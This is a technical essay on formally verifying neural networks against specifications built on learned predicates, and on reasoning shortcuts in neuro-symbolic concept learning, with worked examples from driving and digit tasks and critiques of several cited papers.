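Bottlenecks require control over how the network is built. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, leave the network under test as it is and train another one to define the predicate. Their example is a network f that receives camera images and outputs "left", "right", "accelerate" or "decelerate". It should decelerate when there is a stop sign in front of the car, so they train a specification network g that answers "yes" if it detects one and "no" otherwise. The rule becomes

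for every image x: g(x) = yes → f(x) = decelerate.

In their specification language, the same property has three parts:

{x₁ = x₂}  y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂)  {y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate}

The first part requires both networks to receive the same image. The middle part runs them, and the last part states the condition their outputs must satisfy.

To check the rule, a program translates both networks into arithmetic. Each neuron gets a variable. Most neurons in such networks are ReLUs, which add up their weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a ReLU with inputs X₁, X₂ and so on, the constraint is

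Y = Σ wᵢXᵢ, and (Y ≤ 0 → X = 0), and (Y > 0 → X = Y).

Joining the constraints for all neurons gives one formula for f and another for g. A solver then searches for an image that satisfies both formulas and for which g outputs "yes" while f outputs something other than "decelerate". If the solver finds one, it returns the image as a counterexample. If no such image exists, the rule holds for every possible image. The solver handles g, which defines the predicate, in the same way as f, which drives the car.

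Xie and colleagues built a prototype on Marabou, an existing verifier, and ran 2,200 tasks on small networks. In one group of 50 tasks, g detected a single type of German traffic sign in images of 16 by 16 pixels, and f had to assign that type whenever g detected it. Both networks had three hidden layers, with 12 neurons per layer in f and five per layer in g. The tool proved the property in all 50 tasks, which the researchers think is related to the low resolution. Of the other 2,150 tasks, one ran out of time and the rest ended in counterexamples, as one might expect of networks that were not trained to satisfy the properties.

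A rule about "every image" applies to every array of pixels, but most of these are noise, and a counterexample made of noise is not much use to an engineer. For some tasks, the researchers therefore added a specification network for "realistic image". This was an autoencoder, which compresses an image and rebuilds it, and an image counted as realistic if the rebuilt version was close to the original. The examples they show with this condition looked like digits, whereas without it they could not find any counterexamples that resembled the dataset. But "realistic" is now a learned predicate too, and if the autoencoder rebuilds an unusual street scene badly, the proof does not cover that scene.

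### Errors that both networks share

Let S be the set of images that show a stop sign, G the set for which g outputs "yes", and D the set for which f decelerates. The proof shows that G lies inside D, so the controller decelerates whenever the second network outputs "yes". The engineer wanted to know whether S lies inside D, but the formula does not mention S.

The proof does limit how often f misses real stop signs. Since f decelerates everywhere in G, it can miss only signs that g also misses. If tests show that g misses 1% of signs in some region, f misses at most 1% there. An engineer could get a similar figure by testing f directly, but g needs testing only once and can then be used for many controllers. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply reference networks. This seems worthwhile to me only if the body tests its network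 far more thoroughly than any manufacturer would test its own.

The bound is only as reliable as g. If g labeled every image "no", G would be empty and every controller would pass, including one that never brakes. More generally, the fewer images g labels "yes", the easier the rule is to prove.

If only f misses a sign, g still outputs "yes" for that image, so the solver can return it as a counterexample. If both networks miss the sign, the condition g(x) = yes is false, so the rule holds automatically and the check detects neither error.

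How much this matters depends on how often the errors coincide. Suppose f and g each miss 1% of stop signs at first. Engineers retrain f until the solver finds no more counterexamples, and the retraining does not change what f does on images that g misses. Then f still misses only the signs that both networks missed at the start. If the errors were independent, f would miss 0.01% of signs. If they had a correlation of 0.5, f would miss about 0.5%, some fifty times as many, but the proof would look the same.

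Xie and colleagues call it crucial to train g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors. Using different data helps when a fault, such as a gap in coverage or a labelling mistake, occurs in only one dataset. For example, if f learned only from daytime photographs and g also learned from night-time ones, the solver can find night-time signs that f misses.

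Training the two networks on separate data does not reduce shared errors on a stop sign held by a road worker if neither dataset contains one. Nor does it help if the labellers of both datasets followed the same convention and skipped signs seen at an angle. Some signs, such as those covered in snow, are hard for almost any detector. Both networks also receive the same image, so if glare hides the sign from the camera, neither network can see it. Giving g a different sensor would help, but the formula would then have to state which readings from the two sensors belong to the same scene, which requires a model of the scene. The experiments do not show how much separate training reduces shared errors, because the two networks in each pair came from the same benchmark.

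In *Think-Verify-Revise* (2026), a vision-language model writes logical rules about images, and a separate image network supplies the symbols that ground the rules' predicates. The two networks can make different mistakes, but the check still compares one learned component with another.

### Predicates from image captions

Training a specification network for every predicate takes a lot of labelled data. Mangal and colleagues avoid most of the labelling by using CLIP, a vision-language model trained on images and their captions. CLIP maps images and texts to vectors in a shared space, where a picture of a truck should lie close to the words "a photo of a truck". For the concept "metallic", the researchers averaged the vectors of several captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", and used the average as the concept's direction.

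The network they wanted to verify was a separate image classifier, ResNet18, with a space of its own. They therefore fitted a map from its space to CLIP's,

r(z) = Mz + d,

choosing M and d to bring the mapped vectors as close as possible to CLIP's vectors for the same images. The strength of a concept in an image is the cosine similarity between r(z) and the concept's direction. The basic predicate compares two strengths, so "wheels > ears" is true when "wheels" has the higher similarity. A typical specification is

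predict(truck) → wheels > ears,

which requires the classifier to output "truck" only when wheels are more strongly present than ears.

The predicate can rank one concept as stronger than another even when the image contains neither. A picture with no wheels or ears still has a similarity score for each, and one will usually be higher. The researchers also define hasCon, meaning "the image contains this concept", to hold when the concept is stronger than every other concept on the list. Under a literal reading, no image can contain both "metallic" and "wheels", since each would have to be stronger than the other. A rule that begins "if the image is metallic and has wheels" would then be true of any classifier, because its condition could never be met. In practice, the researchers compare a concept only with ones that are irrelevant to the image, but somebody has to know beforehand which ones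 those are.

The experiments used photographs in ten classes, with 18 annotated attributes. The classifier was right on 96.73% of test images and CLIP on 98.79%. The map between their spaces had an R² of 0.786, leaving about a fifth of the variation unexplained. To test the predicates, the researchers wrote 522 comparisons that should hold for particular classes, 72 of them for trucks, and counted how often each held. The rates for trucks were consistently high, except in comparisons involving the concept "text".

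The proof takes at most a few seconds per specification because the solver handles only linear inequalities. The classifier's last layer, its head, and the map are both linear, and the length of the mapped vector cancels out when two cosines are compared. The solver searches a box in the classifier's internal space, bounded in each dimension by the smallest and largest values observed for images of the class. This box is an approximation, since nobody knows how to describe the set of realistic images exactly. It may contain vectors that no photograph produces, and a new photograph may fall outside it.

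Mangal and colleagues say that their verification is "sound only with respect to the interpretation given to the predicates". Their method also has the kind of shared error described above, because it computes the concept strengths from the classifier's own encoding of the image. In one of their examples, ResNet18 mistook a plane for a ship. CLIP recognised the plane when it processed the photograph directly, but when the researchers mapped ResNet18's vector into CLIP's space, the result was "ship". An encoding error can therefore change both the prediction and the predicates. Computing the predicates with CLIP's own image encoder would remove their dependence on ResNet18's encoding, but the verifier would then have to reason about CLIP's encoder as well, which the map was meant to avoid.

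Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, used this discrepancy to debug classifiers. When a classifier makes a mistake, they attribute it to the encoder if CLIP classifies the image correctly but gives a different answer for the mapped vector, and otherwise to the head. They traced about 40% of ordinary misclassifications to the encoder, and 90% of those caused by adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations designed to fool a network. A proof that covers only the head would therefore leave out a large share of the errors, although these figures assume that the map is good.

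The same predicates can also help detect mistakes during operation. The researchers compared the truth values for a new image with typical values for correctly and incorrectly classified images, and detected both kinds of mistake with about 80% accuracy. This is accurate enough to catch some errors, but far from what a rule containing "always" requires.

### Patterns in the network's own activations

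In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) define a predicate as a pattern of on and off neurons in the tested network, so they don't need a second network. To find the pattern for the handwritten digit 1, they run all training images of a 1 through the network. Neurons that are on for at least a fraction δ of the images must be on, neurons that are off for at least that fraction must be off, and the rest may be either. An image follows the pattern if it produces all the required on and off states.

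Lowering δ adds neurons to the pattern, so fewer images match it. At δ = 1, the pattern for the digit 1 matched 1,124 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 and eight images of other digits. At δ = 0.99, it matched 959 (84%) of the images of a 1, and at 0.90 only 126. Across all ten digits, no pattern at 0.99 matched more than four test images of other digits.

Using Marabou, the researchers proved that every input that follows the 0.99 pattern for 1 gets the output "1". They also proved that no input can follow the patterns for two different digits at δ = 0.99, whereas at δ = 1 they could construct inputs that followed the patterns for any two. These proofs cover a much broader range of inputs than the usual approach, which certifies small neighbourhoods around training images and, by the researchers' account, covered none of the test images.

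The proof certifies a link between the network's hidden neurons and its output. Both sides of the implication come from the same network, so neither provides an independent check on whether the network recognizes a 1 correctly. Geng and colleagues show a test image labeled 7 that matches a verified pattern for 1. They blame the dataset because the image looks ambiguous to people too, and they may well be right. But the proof would still hold if the label were correct and the network wrong.

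### From problem variables to network inputs

A translation can go wrong even when people can state the predicate exactly. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe an "embedding gap" between the variables in which people think about a problem and the vectors that a network processes. A program typically converts a problem-level object into a vector, runs the network f, and converts the result back. If pre and post are the two conversions and s is the surrounding program, the system as a whole is s(post ∘ f ∘ pre), and a proof that it is safe has three steps:

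1. f has some property Ξ, stated over vectors.
2. Any network with property Ξ, once placed between pre and post, has a property Φ, stated in the problem's own terms.
3. Any function with property Φ makes the program s safe.

Most verifiers deal only with the first step. If nobody proves the second, the result is a theorem about vectors, and what the vectors represent remains an informal assumption.

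A specification can refer to the wrong quantity even when it uses no learned predicate. For example, a network in a chemical plant might receive pressure in scaled form, x = (pressure − 50)/10, and an engineer might prove that it opens a relief valve whenever x is above 3, which means above 80 bar. If someone later retrains the network on new data and scales by (pressure − 60)/20 but leaves the query unchanged, the proof may succeed again, even though x = 3 now means 120 bar.

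Cordeiro and colleagues give an example with a yes-or-no input x, which a network might receive as 1 or 0. Requiring x to be exactly 0 or 1 forces the verifier to consider separate cases, and the computation required grows quickly with the number of such inputs. People therefore usually allow any value between 0 and 1, including values like 0.97 that have no meaning in the problem. This particular shortcut is safe because a property that holds on the whole interval also holds at both ends, but the verifier may report counterexamples that cannot occur.

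The specification language Vehicle is designed to close the gap. Users state the property in problem terms and write the conversions as part of the specification, and a compiler produces the queries over vectors. Vehicle can also pass the result to Agda, a system for writing machine-checked proofs, where users can prove properties of the surrounding program. Cordeiro and colleagues knew of no other language that supported this. Vehicle would catch the pressure mistake if the specification and the running system use the same scaling.

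For a camera, though, the conversion from problem variables to network inputs includes the street, the light and the lens, and no one can write that down. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, propose to substitute a simulator, whose conversion is a program. A configuration s lists how many pedestrians there are, where they stand, what the weather is like and so on, and the simulator turns it into an image, sim(s). A specification can then use the simulator's parameters as its vocabulary:

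for every configuration s: Φ(s, f(sim(s))).

When the images come from a simulator, "pedestrian" needs no detector, because the simulator's configuration specifies where the pedestrians are. A proof would cover every image the simulator could produce, not only those generated for a test.

They also suggest splitting f into a perception part p, which recovers the configuration from the image, and a reasoning part that decides what to do. This resembles a concept bottleneck with the simulator's parameters as concepts. Ideally p(sim(s)) = s for every s, but they also allow a tolerance:

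‖s − p(sim(s))‖ ≤ ε.

If two configurations produce the same image, p must give the same answer for both, so the configurations can differ by at most 2ε. Suppose one contains a pedestrian completely hidden behind a van and the other does not. If the distance measure counts pedestrians, ε must be at least one half, for the same reason that no grounding can separate world states that an encoder has merged.

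Girard-Satabin and colleagues acknowledge that the proof transfers to real roads only if the simulator is realistic and covers the relevant situations. They mention a fatal crash in which a car's camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky, a combination that a human test designer is unlikely to think of. A simulator can generate such a scene only if its parameters allow it. The verifier also needs the simulator as a logical formula, and they left the tool for converting it to future work. Their toy test case was a short script that drew single-pixel obstacles on a small black-and-white image, and they postponed its results to a later version of the paper.

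### How much a verifier can handle

Deciding whether a network satisfies a property is NP-hard in general, as *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes, although verifiers have become much faster in recent years. Each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with n of them has up to 2^n cases to check. Adding a specification network with k ReLUs raises this limit to 2^(n+k), and a good solver has to rule out most of the cases without checking each one.

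The traffic-sign networks had 51 hidden neurons in total. Geng and colleagues used networks with up to six layers of 256 neurons, and another with 2,568 ReLUs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that verification is currently difficult for networks with more than a few million neurons. That figure covers the field as a whole, including simpler properties of single networks.

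Until recently, VNN-LIB, the standard query language for verifiers, could not express a property of two networks. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) allows several networks in one query. It can also refer to hidden neurons, which is necessary for predicates built from probes or activation patterns. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) shows how to translate specifications over several ReLU networks into linear arithmetic, so an algorithm can in principle always decide whether they hold.

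Existing verifiers still have trouble checking such specifications. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) reports tests of a tool that passes them to existing verifiers. With a one-hour limit, two of the three verifiers ran out of time on a property of two networks connected in sequence, and the third failed to prove it, most likely because it found a counterexample. Every verifier ran out of time on a second property, which compared the outputs of two networks.

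These limits favour small specification networks and coarse images, which make it harder for g to recognise what it is supposed to. For example, a pedestrian 20 metres away is narrower than one pixel in an image that is 16 pixels wide and covers a 60-degree view.

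## Concepts that satisfy every rule but mean the wrong thing

Concept labels are expensive, so engineers often try to train a network to learn concepts without them. They write rules that connect the concepts to a decision, collect scenes for which they know the right decision, and train the network until its concepts, combined with the rules, produce that decision. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) reviews what can go wrong. It covers systems laid out like a concept bottleneck, except that a fixed layer of logic computes the answer and training compares only this answer with a label. It calls the network that outputs the concepts the concept extractor.

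A reasoning shortcut is an assignment of meanings to concepts that satisfies all the rules and training labels but is not the intended one. Training cannot correct this error, because a network with a shortcut fits the labels as well as one with the intended concepts.

### Counting the shortcuts in a driving rule

The review's main example is a simplified version of BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam images labelled with driving actions. It has two concepts, ped as before and red for "the light is red", and one rule:

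ped ∨ red ⇔ stop

The car stops exactly when there is a pedestrian, a red light or both. Suppose the training images cover all four combinations and every label is correct.

Let α be the function that takes the true combination in a scene to the combination the network outputs, and let β be the function by which the rule turns a combination into an action. The network gets every label right if

β(α(c)) = β(c) for every combination c in the training data.

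We can write each combination as (ped, red). Only (0,0) means "go", so α must leave it unchanged. The other three combinations all mean "stop", so α can send each to any of the three. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 functions that preserve every label. Only the function that leaves all four combinations unchanged is the intended one.

Some of the 26 shortcuts are more dangerous than others. In 15 of them, the network misses the pedestrian in at least one kind of scene. In another eight, it finds every pedestrian but also outputs ped for a red light with nobody there. In the remaining three, as in the intended function, ped is correct in every scene.

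If the data include every combination and the network can represent any function, M combinations that lead to the same label contribute a factor of M^M to the count, so the count grows very quickly. Suppose a third concept stands for a green light, and the car may go only if the light is green and there is no pedestrian or red light. Seven of the eight combinations then mean "stop", and 7^7 = 823,543 functions preserve every label.

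These counts show that collecting more images of the same four kinds would not rule out any of the 27 functions, since all of them already give the right answer for every such image. The counts don't give the probability that a network will learn a shortcut, because training may favour some functions over others. They also leave out mixtures, where the network outputs ped for some red lights and red for others.

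### When the rule changes

A car with a shortcut can drive correctly for as long as the rule stays the same. Marconato and colleagues imagine reusing the concept extractor in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. Suppose the network has swapped the two concepts:

| Scene | Network's output | Action under the normal rule | Action in an emergency | Correct action in an emergency |
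|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | neither | go | go | go |
| Red light only | ped | stop | stop | go |
| Pedestrian only | red | stop | go | stop |
| Both | both | stop | stop | stop |

Under the normal rule, all four actions are right. In an emergency, the ambulance waits at an empty crossing and drives into a pedestrian where there is no red light. The logic works correctly in both cases. The car's explanations are wrong even under the normal rule, because they would attribute a stop for a pedestrian to a red light. A verifier that uses the extractor to define "pedestrian" would make the same error.

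Training on both tasks from the start removes most of the ambiguity. In the emergency task, the car stops exactly when a pedestrian is present. Each scene has two labels, one for each task. The empty road is labeled (go, go), a red light alone is (stop, go), and the two scenes with a pedestrian are both (stop, stop). Only the last two can still be confused, so 1 × 1 × 2² = 4 functions remain.

They are the same four functions in which ped is right everywhere. They differ only in whether the network also outputs red when there is a pedestrian, which affects neither action. However, the second task works so well because its label is equivalent to the pedestrian concept. Whoever records whether the ambulance should have stopped also records whether a pedestrian was there, so the engineers are still, in effect, labelling pedestrians.

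Rules in temporal logic have shortcuts too. In another of the review's examples, an agent must reach a pickaxe and a gem before a door, and always avoid lava. Its rewards depend only on its progress through the formula. The pickaxe and the gem play the same role in the formula, so the network can swap the two concepts without losing any reward. Researchers counted such shortcuts in the temporal formulas commonly used for this kind of training and found an extremely high number. Swaps did not harm learning on a single task, but they can cause problems when someone reuses the concepts in other tasks.

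### What determines the number of shortcuts

According to Marconato and colleagues, the number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the coverage of the training data, the functions the network can represent, and the training loss.

The rules determine how many combinations of concept values share a label. If two concepts each take the value 0 or 1 and the label is 2C₁ + C₂, each of the four combinations has a different label, so no shortcut exists as long as the data include all four. If the label is C₁ ∨ C₂, three combinations share a label, as in the driving example.

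Gaps in the data add shortcuts because the labels don't constrain α on combinations that never appear. If no training image shows a pedestrian and a red light together, α can map that combination to any of the four combinations, including (0,0). The number of functions that fit the labels rises from 27 to 36, and nine of them make the car drive on when a pedestrian and a red light are both present.

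Digit addition, the field's standard test problem, shows how a little more data can rule out shortcuts. A network sees images of two handwritten digits and learns to output their sum. Suppose it has only two examples, a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 2 and a 3 with the label 5. If it processes each digit separately, it could interpret the 4 as any digit from 0 to 9 and adjust the 5 to match. It could interpret the 2 and 3 in six ways. That makes 60 possible interpretations, and 59 of them are shortcuts. If the engineers add two 5s with the label 10, the network must interpret 5 correctly, and so 4 as well. Adding a 3 and a 5 with the label 8 then determines 3, and therefore 2, which leaves only the correct interpretation.

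Restricting what the network can represent also reduces the number of shortcuts. Suppose the label shows whether two bits differ. A network that processes both bits together can fit the labels in 16 ways, but one that applies the same function to each bit separately can fit them in only two, by outputting both bits correctly or by flipping both.

In the driving example, separate processing would leave no shortcuts if ped depended only on the part of the image that might contain a pedestrian and red only on the traffic light. But someone would first have to find those parts. The review mentions that engineers can use object detectors for this, but the detectors' errors then affect the training. The detectors must also recognise pedestrians, so their grounding needs checking too.

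The loss can exclude some interpretations by requiring more than correct labels. Engineers can add a second network that reconstructs the image from the concepts, and penalize poor reconstructions. In the small addition problem, the first network might map both 2 and 5 to "4". Both sums could still be right, but the second network would receive the same concept for two different digits and could not reliably draw the right one. However, this penalty does not exclude interpretations that map each digit to a different value, such as 2 to 4, 3 to 1, 4 to 3 and 5 to 6.

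### When correct labels guarantee correct concepts

If there are no deterministic shortcuts, any model that fits the labels perfectly in the limit of unlimited data has the right concepts on the kinds of scenes in its training data. This theorem assumes that the image determines the true concepts, that the concepts determine the label, and that the logic layer satisfies a condition called extremality. Under extremality, a network that splits its probability between two concept combinations with different labels must give its most likely label less probability than if it had put all its probability on one combination. Systems based on probabilistic logic meet this condition. Without it, a network may fit the labels with a mixture of concepts even where no deterministic shortcut exists.

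The first condition fails if the sensors or an earlier encoder merge scenes that differ in a concept. When it holds, the theorem identifies a property of the task that engineers can check before training.

Few realistic tasks pass this check without further restrictions. Another theorem in the review shows that if the network can represent any function and some label can come from more than one combination of concepts, then some network predicts every label correctly but has an arbitrarily large loss on its concepts. The full BDD-OIA dataset has 21 yes-or-no concepts and four actions, which give about 2.1 million combinations of concepts but at most 16 combinations of actions. No set of rules can therefore make the labels alone identify the concepts.

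For networks that process each object separately with the same function, a weaker condition is enough. With k objects, k copies of one concept must never give the same label as k copies of another. Digit addition satisfies this because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on have different sums, but the two-bit problem does not, because two 0s and two 1s are both labelled "equal". When the condition holds and the label error is small, the concept error is at most of the order of the label error to the power 1/k. For pairs of digits, this means that reducing the label error a hundredfold reduces the bound on the concept error tenfold.

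The theorems so far assume that people wrote the rules. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that learn the rules as well as the concepts. Such a model can have a joint shortcut, where the concepts, the rules or both are wrong but the two together fit the labels.

In one example, the label shows whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs are even-even, odd-odd and odd-even, but never even-odd. A network can output 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, and then learn to subtract the second number from the first. This gives the correct label for every training pair, but for an even digit followed by an odd one it gives −1, which is not a possible label.

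In this setting the concepts start without names, so Bortolotti and colleagues accept any renaming or reordering of the concepts that the learned rules undo. They prove a corresponding theorem. If there are no deterministic joint shortcuts and the logic layer satisfies extremality, a model that fits the labels perfectly has the intended concepts and rules, up to such a renaming. The requirement is much harder to meet. For the odd-or-even task with digits from 0 to 4, they report 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 joint shortcuts when the model learns it. (For a network that applies one function to both digits, I count 179 rather than 64, but this hardly changes the comparison.)

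### Label accuracy and concept accuracy in experiments

Bortolotti and colleagues also measured how often networks learn shortcuts in practice. They trained several kinds of model on labels alone and then compared the concepts with human annotations. Before scoring the concepts, they matched the model's outputs to the true concepts by the reordering that gave the highest correlation, so a simple change of names would not lower the score. These are some of their F1 scores:

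| Task | Rules | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | given | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Whether the sum is odd | given | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Whether the sum is odd | learned | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Classifying scenes of simple objects (Clevr) | given | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Driving (BDD-OIA) | given | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Driving (BDD-OIA) | learned | 0.62 | 0.43 |

The models that are given the rules use DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic. The models that learn the rules are a probabilistic-logic model for the digits and a concept bottleneck model, trained without concept labels, for driving.

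The results on the digit tasks agree well with the theory. Addition has no shortcuts when the network processes each digit separately, and the network learned the concepts almost perfectly. The odd-or-even task has many shortcuts, and concept accuracy fell sharply while label accuracy stayed at 0.99. Both tasks use the same kind of images, so the difficulty of recognising the digits cannot explain the drop.

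The network appears to have learned only whether each digit was odd or even, which is all the task required. Bortolotti and colleagues measured how far each model merged different concepts, and the result for this one was 0.80, which means it used only two of the ten digit values. If a network outputs one value for all even digits and another for all odd ones, each of these two values is right a fifth of the time and has an F1 of 1/3. The other eight have an F1 of zero, so the average over ten digits is 0.067, which rounds to the network's score of 0.07.

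The driving result is harder to interpret because some concept errors may be failures of recognition: the label F1 of 0.69 is well below the perfect fit that the theorems assume. The DeepProbLog model merged concepts heavily, scoring 0.88 on the same measure of merging. The concept bottleneck scored only 0.06, but its concepts were hardly better than the DeepProbLog model's.

They then left pairs of an even digit followed by an odd one out of the training data for the odd-or-even task, and tested the model on them. Without concept labels, a concept bottleneck reached a label F1 of 0.99 on familiar kinds of pairs and 0.01 on the missing kind. Full concept labels raised the score on the missing kind to 0.40. It reached 0.97 only when the researchers also trained the rule layer directly on the true concepts and their answers. Correct concepts were therefore not enough when the model could still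 learn the wrong rule.

### Checking whether the rules leave only one meaning

If people write the rules explicitly, a program can search for shortcuts before training. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat this search as a constraint problem. A function φ assigns a concept to each output of the network, and they ask whether the constraints allow any φ other than the intended one.

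In their first example, four outputs n₀, n₁, n₂ and n₃ should mean 0, 1, 2 and 3, and there are two constraints:

φ(n₀) + φ(n₃) = 3 and φ(n₁) + φ(n₂) = 3.

The mapping from outputs to digits must be a bijection, meaning that each output gets a different digit. The pairs of digits that add up to 3 are 0 and 3, and 1 and 2. Either pair can go to n₀ and n₃, and each pair can go in either order, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 valid assignments.

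They write that the additional constraint φ(n₁) = 1 reduces the eight assignments to four, but it leaves two. If n₁ is 1, n₂ must be 2, and n₀ and n₃ must be 0 and 3 in either order. Four would be correct only if different outputs could have the same digit, but then there would be 16 assignments to begin with, not eight. In a later example in the paper, they fix n₀ instead and correctly count two remaining assignments.

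Checking whether any two concepts can be swapped can miss a shortcut. Suppose three outputs should mean 0, 1 and 2, and the constraints require each output to be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two digits breaks a constraint, but the assignments (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) satisfy every constraint. A thorough check therefore also has to consider cycles of three or more concepts.

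This check is computationally hard in general. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether the intended bijection is the only one is coNP-complete. A program can quickly verify a proposed shortcut, but no known method gives a similarly short proof, in every case, that no shortcut exists. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Given a list of possible constraints that each fix the meaning of one or more outputs, finding the smallest selection that removes every shortcut is NP-hard.

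These are worst-case results, and small problems can still be easy. On eight benchmark tasks, their program took about half a second or less per task, although it stopped counting at 10,000 alternatives. It reached that limit on both driving tasks, even when it considered only bijections. For these tasks, they used a few synthetic examples instead of the full training data, and the full data might exclude some of the alternatives.

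The restriction to bijections leaves out the merged concepts that Bortolotti and colleagues observed. One benchmark, MNIST-Half, has five digits and these constraints:

φ(n₀) + φ(n₀) = 0, φ(n₀) + φ(n₁) = 1, φ(n₂) + φ(n₃) = 5, φ(n₂) + φ(n₄) = 6.

The assignments (0, 1, 3, 2, 3) and (0, 1, 4, 1, 2) satisfy every constraint, as does the intended one, (0, 1, 2, 3, 4), but only the intended one uses each digit once. Enforcing bijections removed all shortcuts in two of eight tasks, including this one. But a network trained on sums won't necessarily learn a bijection, so an engineer should run the check with repeated digits allowed unless something in the training prevents them.

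When the constraints leave several assignments, people can ask for the true meaning of one output at a time. If there are k shortcuts among the bijections and r concepts, at least ⌈log_r(k+1)⌉ answers are necessary, because each answer has at most r possible values. Asking about every output on which the valid assignments disagree is always enough. In the four-output example, k is 7 and r is 4, so at least two answers are necessary and four are always enough. Two suffice if the questions are about n₀ and n₁. But if they are about n₀ and n₃, the second answer adds nothing, because the constraint and the first answer already determine n₃.

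Takemura and colleagues also tested a repair algorithm that finds a shortcut, fixes the meaning of one output where the shortcut is wrong, and repeats. When allowed to repeat these steps, it removed all shortcuts in six of the eight tasks. For BDD-OIA, it had to fix the meaning of all 21 outputs, so the rules saved no labelling.

The query bounds also assume that each output has one consistent meaning. In the driving example, a network may output ped correctly when the light is green and incorrectly when it is red. A single question about a pedestrian at a green light would not reveal the error, so people would have to ask about each combination of concepts.

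### The cost and effect of countermeasures

Marconato and colleagues compare many ways to reduce shortcuts. The more reliable ones usually require more information from people:

| Method | Main cost | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | People annotate concepts in many scenes | Can remove every shortcut, but may require labels for every combination |
| Prototypes | People label a few examples per concept | Strong if examples of each concept form a separate cluster |
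| Additional tasks | People label the same concepts' effects on other decisions | Depends on which concepts the new tasks distinguish |
| Additional rules | Experts find and write constraints | Can separate particular concepts, with no general guarantee |
| Separate processing of objects | Engineers must isolate each object in the image | Large reduction where objects are easy to separate |
| Reconstruction | A second network redraws the image | Prevents merging but allows swaps; impractical for street scenes |
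| Contrastive learning | Training on altered copies of images | Discourages merging, without a guarantee |
| Entropy term | Little extra computation | Spreads outputs over more concepts, without a guarantee |

Even with concept labels, a flexible network may learn the right concepts for every labelled combination and the wrong ones for the rest. With 21 concepts, there are 2.1 million combinations, too many to label. Vision-language models can supply labels more cheaply, but the review cites evidence that they get some basic visual concepts wrong.

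Prototypes currently give the best results for the least labelling. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) have the network place images in a space where similar images are close together. A concept's prototype is the average position of its labelled examples, and the network assigns concepts to new images by their distance from the prototypes. With one labelled example per concept, DeepProbLog's concept F1 rose from 4% to 96% on the digit task MNIST-EvenOdd and from 25% to 94% on the visual logic task Kand-Logic.

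If the concepts form separate clusters, one labelled example of each reduces the number of deterministic shortcuts as much as full concept labels would. Handwritten digits meet this condition more easily than pedestrians do. If the network places people wheeling bicycles near cyclists, a prototype based on ordinary pedestrians may miss them. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report significant improvements on BDD-OIA, but the review does not list their method as removing all shortcuts there, nor any of the other three methods in its comparison that had been tested on BDD-OIA, including concept labels.

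Adding a task can exclude some wrong interpretations and leave others. In the small addition problem, if the network must also output whether the first digit is larger, it can still read 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. Marconato and colleagues recommend adding the product instead, and state that only the intended interpretation then fits the two examples. In fact four interpretations fit, because swapping two numbers changes neither their sum nor their product. The network can still read every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4, and it can swap 2 and 3 in the same way. An example with two 5s would rule out the first swap, and one with two 3s would rule out the second. It is easy to make such errors when counting interpretations by hand, so it is better to count them with a program.

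Adding a rule can take much less work if the rule happens to separate the right concepts. For example, a rule might forbid red and green lights at the same time. A network that outputs red for a pedestrian crossing in front of a green light breaks this rule. This only works if the data include such scenes and the network already recognises green lights, since otherwise it could satisfy the rule by not outputting green. For digit addition, there is no useful rule to add without changing what addition means.

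Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, distinguish shortcuts that satisfy a constraint trivially from those that give the concepts a different interpretation. For example, a network that never outputs ped trivially satisfies "if there is a pedestrian, stop". This matters most when only some examples have labels and the constraints provide most of the training signal. Their method encourages a one-to-one match between the network's outputs and the symbols in the rules, which makes merging concepts less likely, but such a match can still swap two concepts, as the four-output example shows.

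Engineers can also leave the concepts unnamed during training and name them afterwards by comparing them with labelled examples. Naming them afterwards corrects a swap, because each output still corresponds to one true concept, but it cannot separate concepts that the network has merged, such as all the even digits. It therefore makes sense to add a method that discourages merging, and the review recommends an entropy term, contrastive learning or reconstruction. However, in Bortolotti and colleagues' experiments on learned rules, only contrastive learning consistently reduced merging, and none of the three made the concepts or rules more accurate.

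### Making the network uncertain where the concepts are ambiguous

When no practical method removes the shortcuts, engineers can still try to find out which concepts they affect. An ordinary network's confidence scores are little help, since they tend to be very high even for concepts the network has confused. BEARS, which Marconato and colleagues describe in their review, trains several concept extractors on the same labels and rules, with an extra loss term that encourages them to use different concepts, and then averages their outputs.

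In the driving example, one extractor might output ped for both pedestrians and red lights, while another outputs red for both. Each chooses the right action. Averaging their outputs gives ped and red a probability of 0.5 each. The extractors agree on green lights, so the average there stays near 0 or 1. The uncertainty shows which concepts the labels and rules have not determined, and engineers can calculate it without concept labels.

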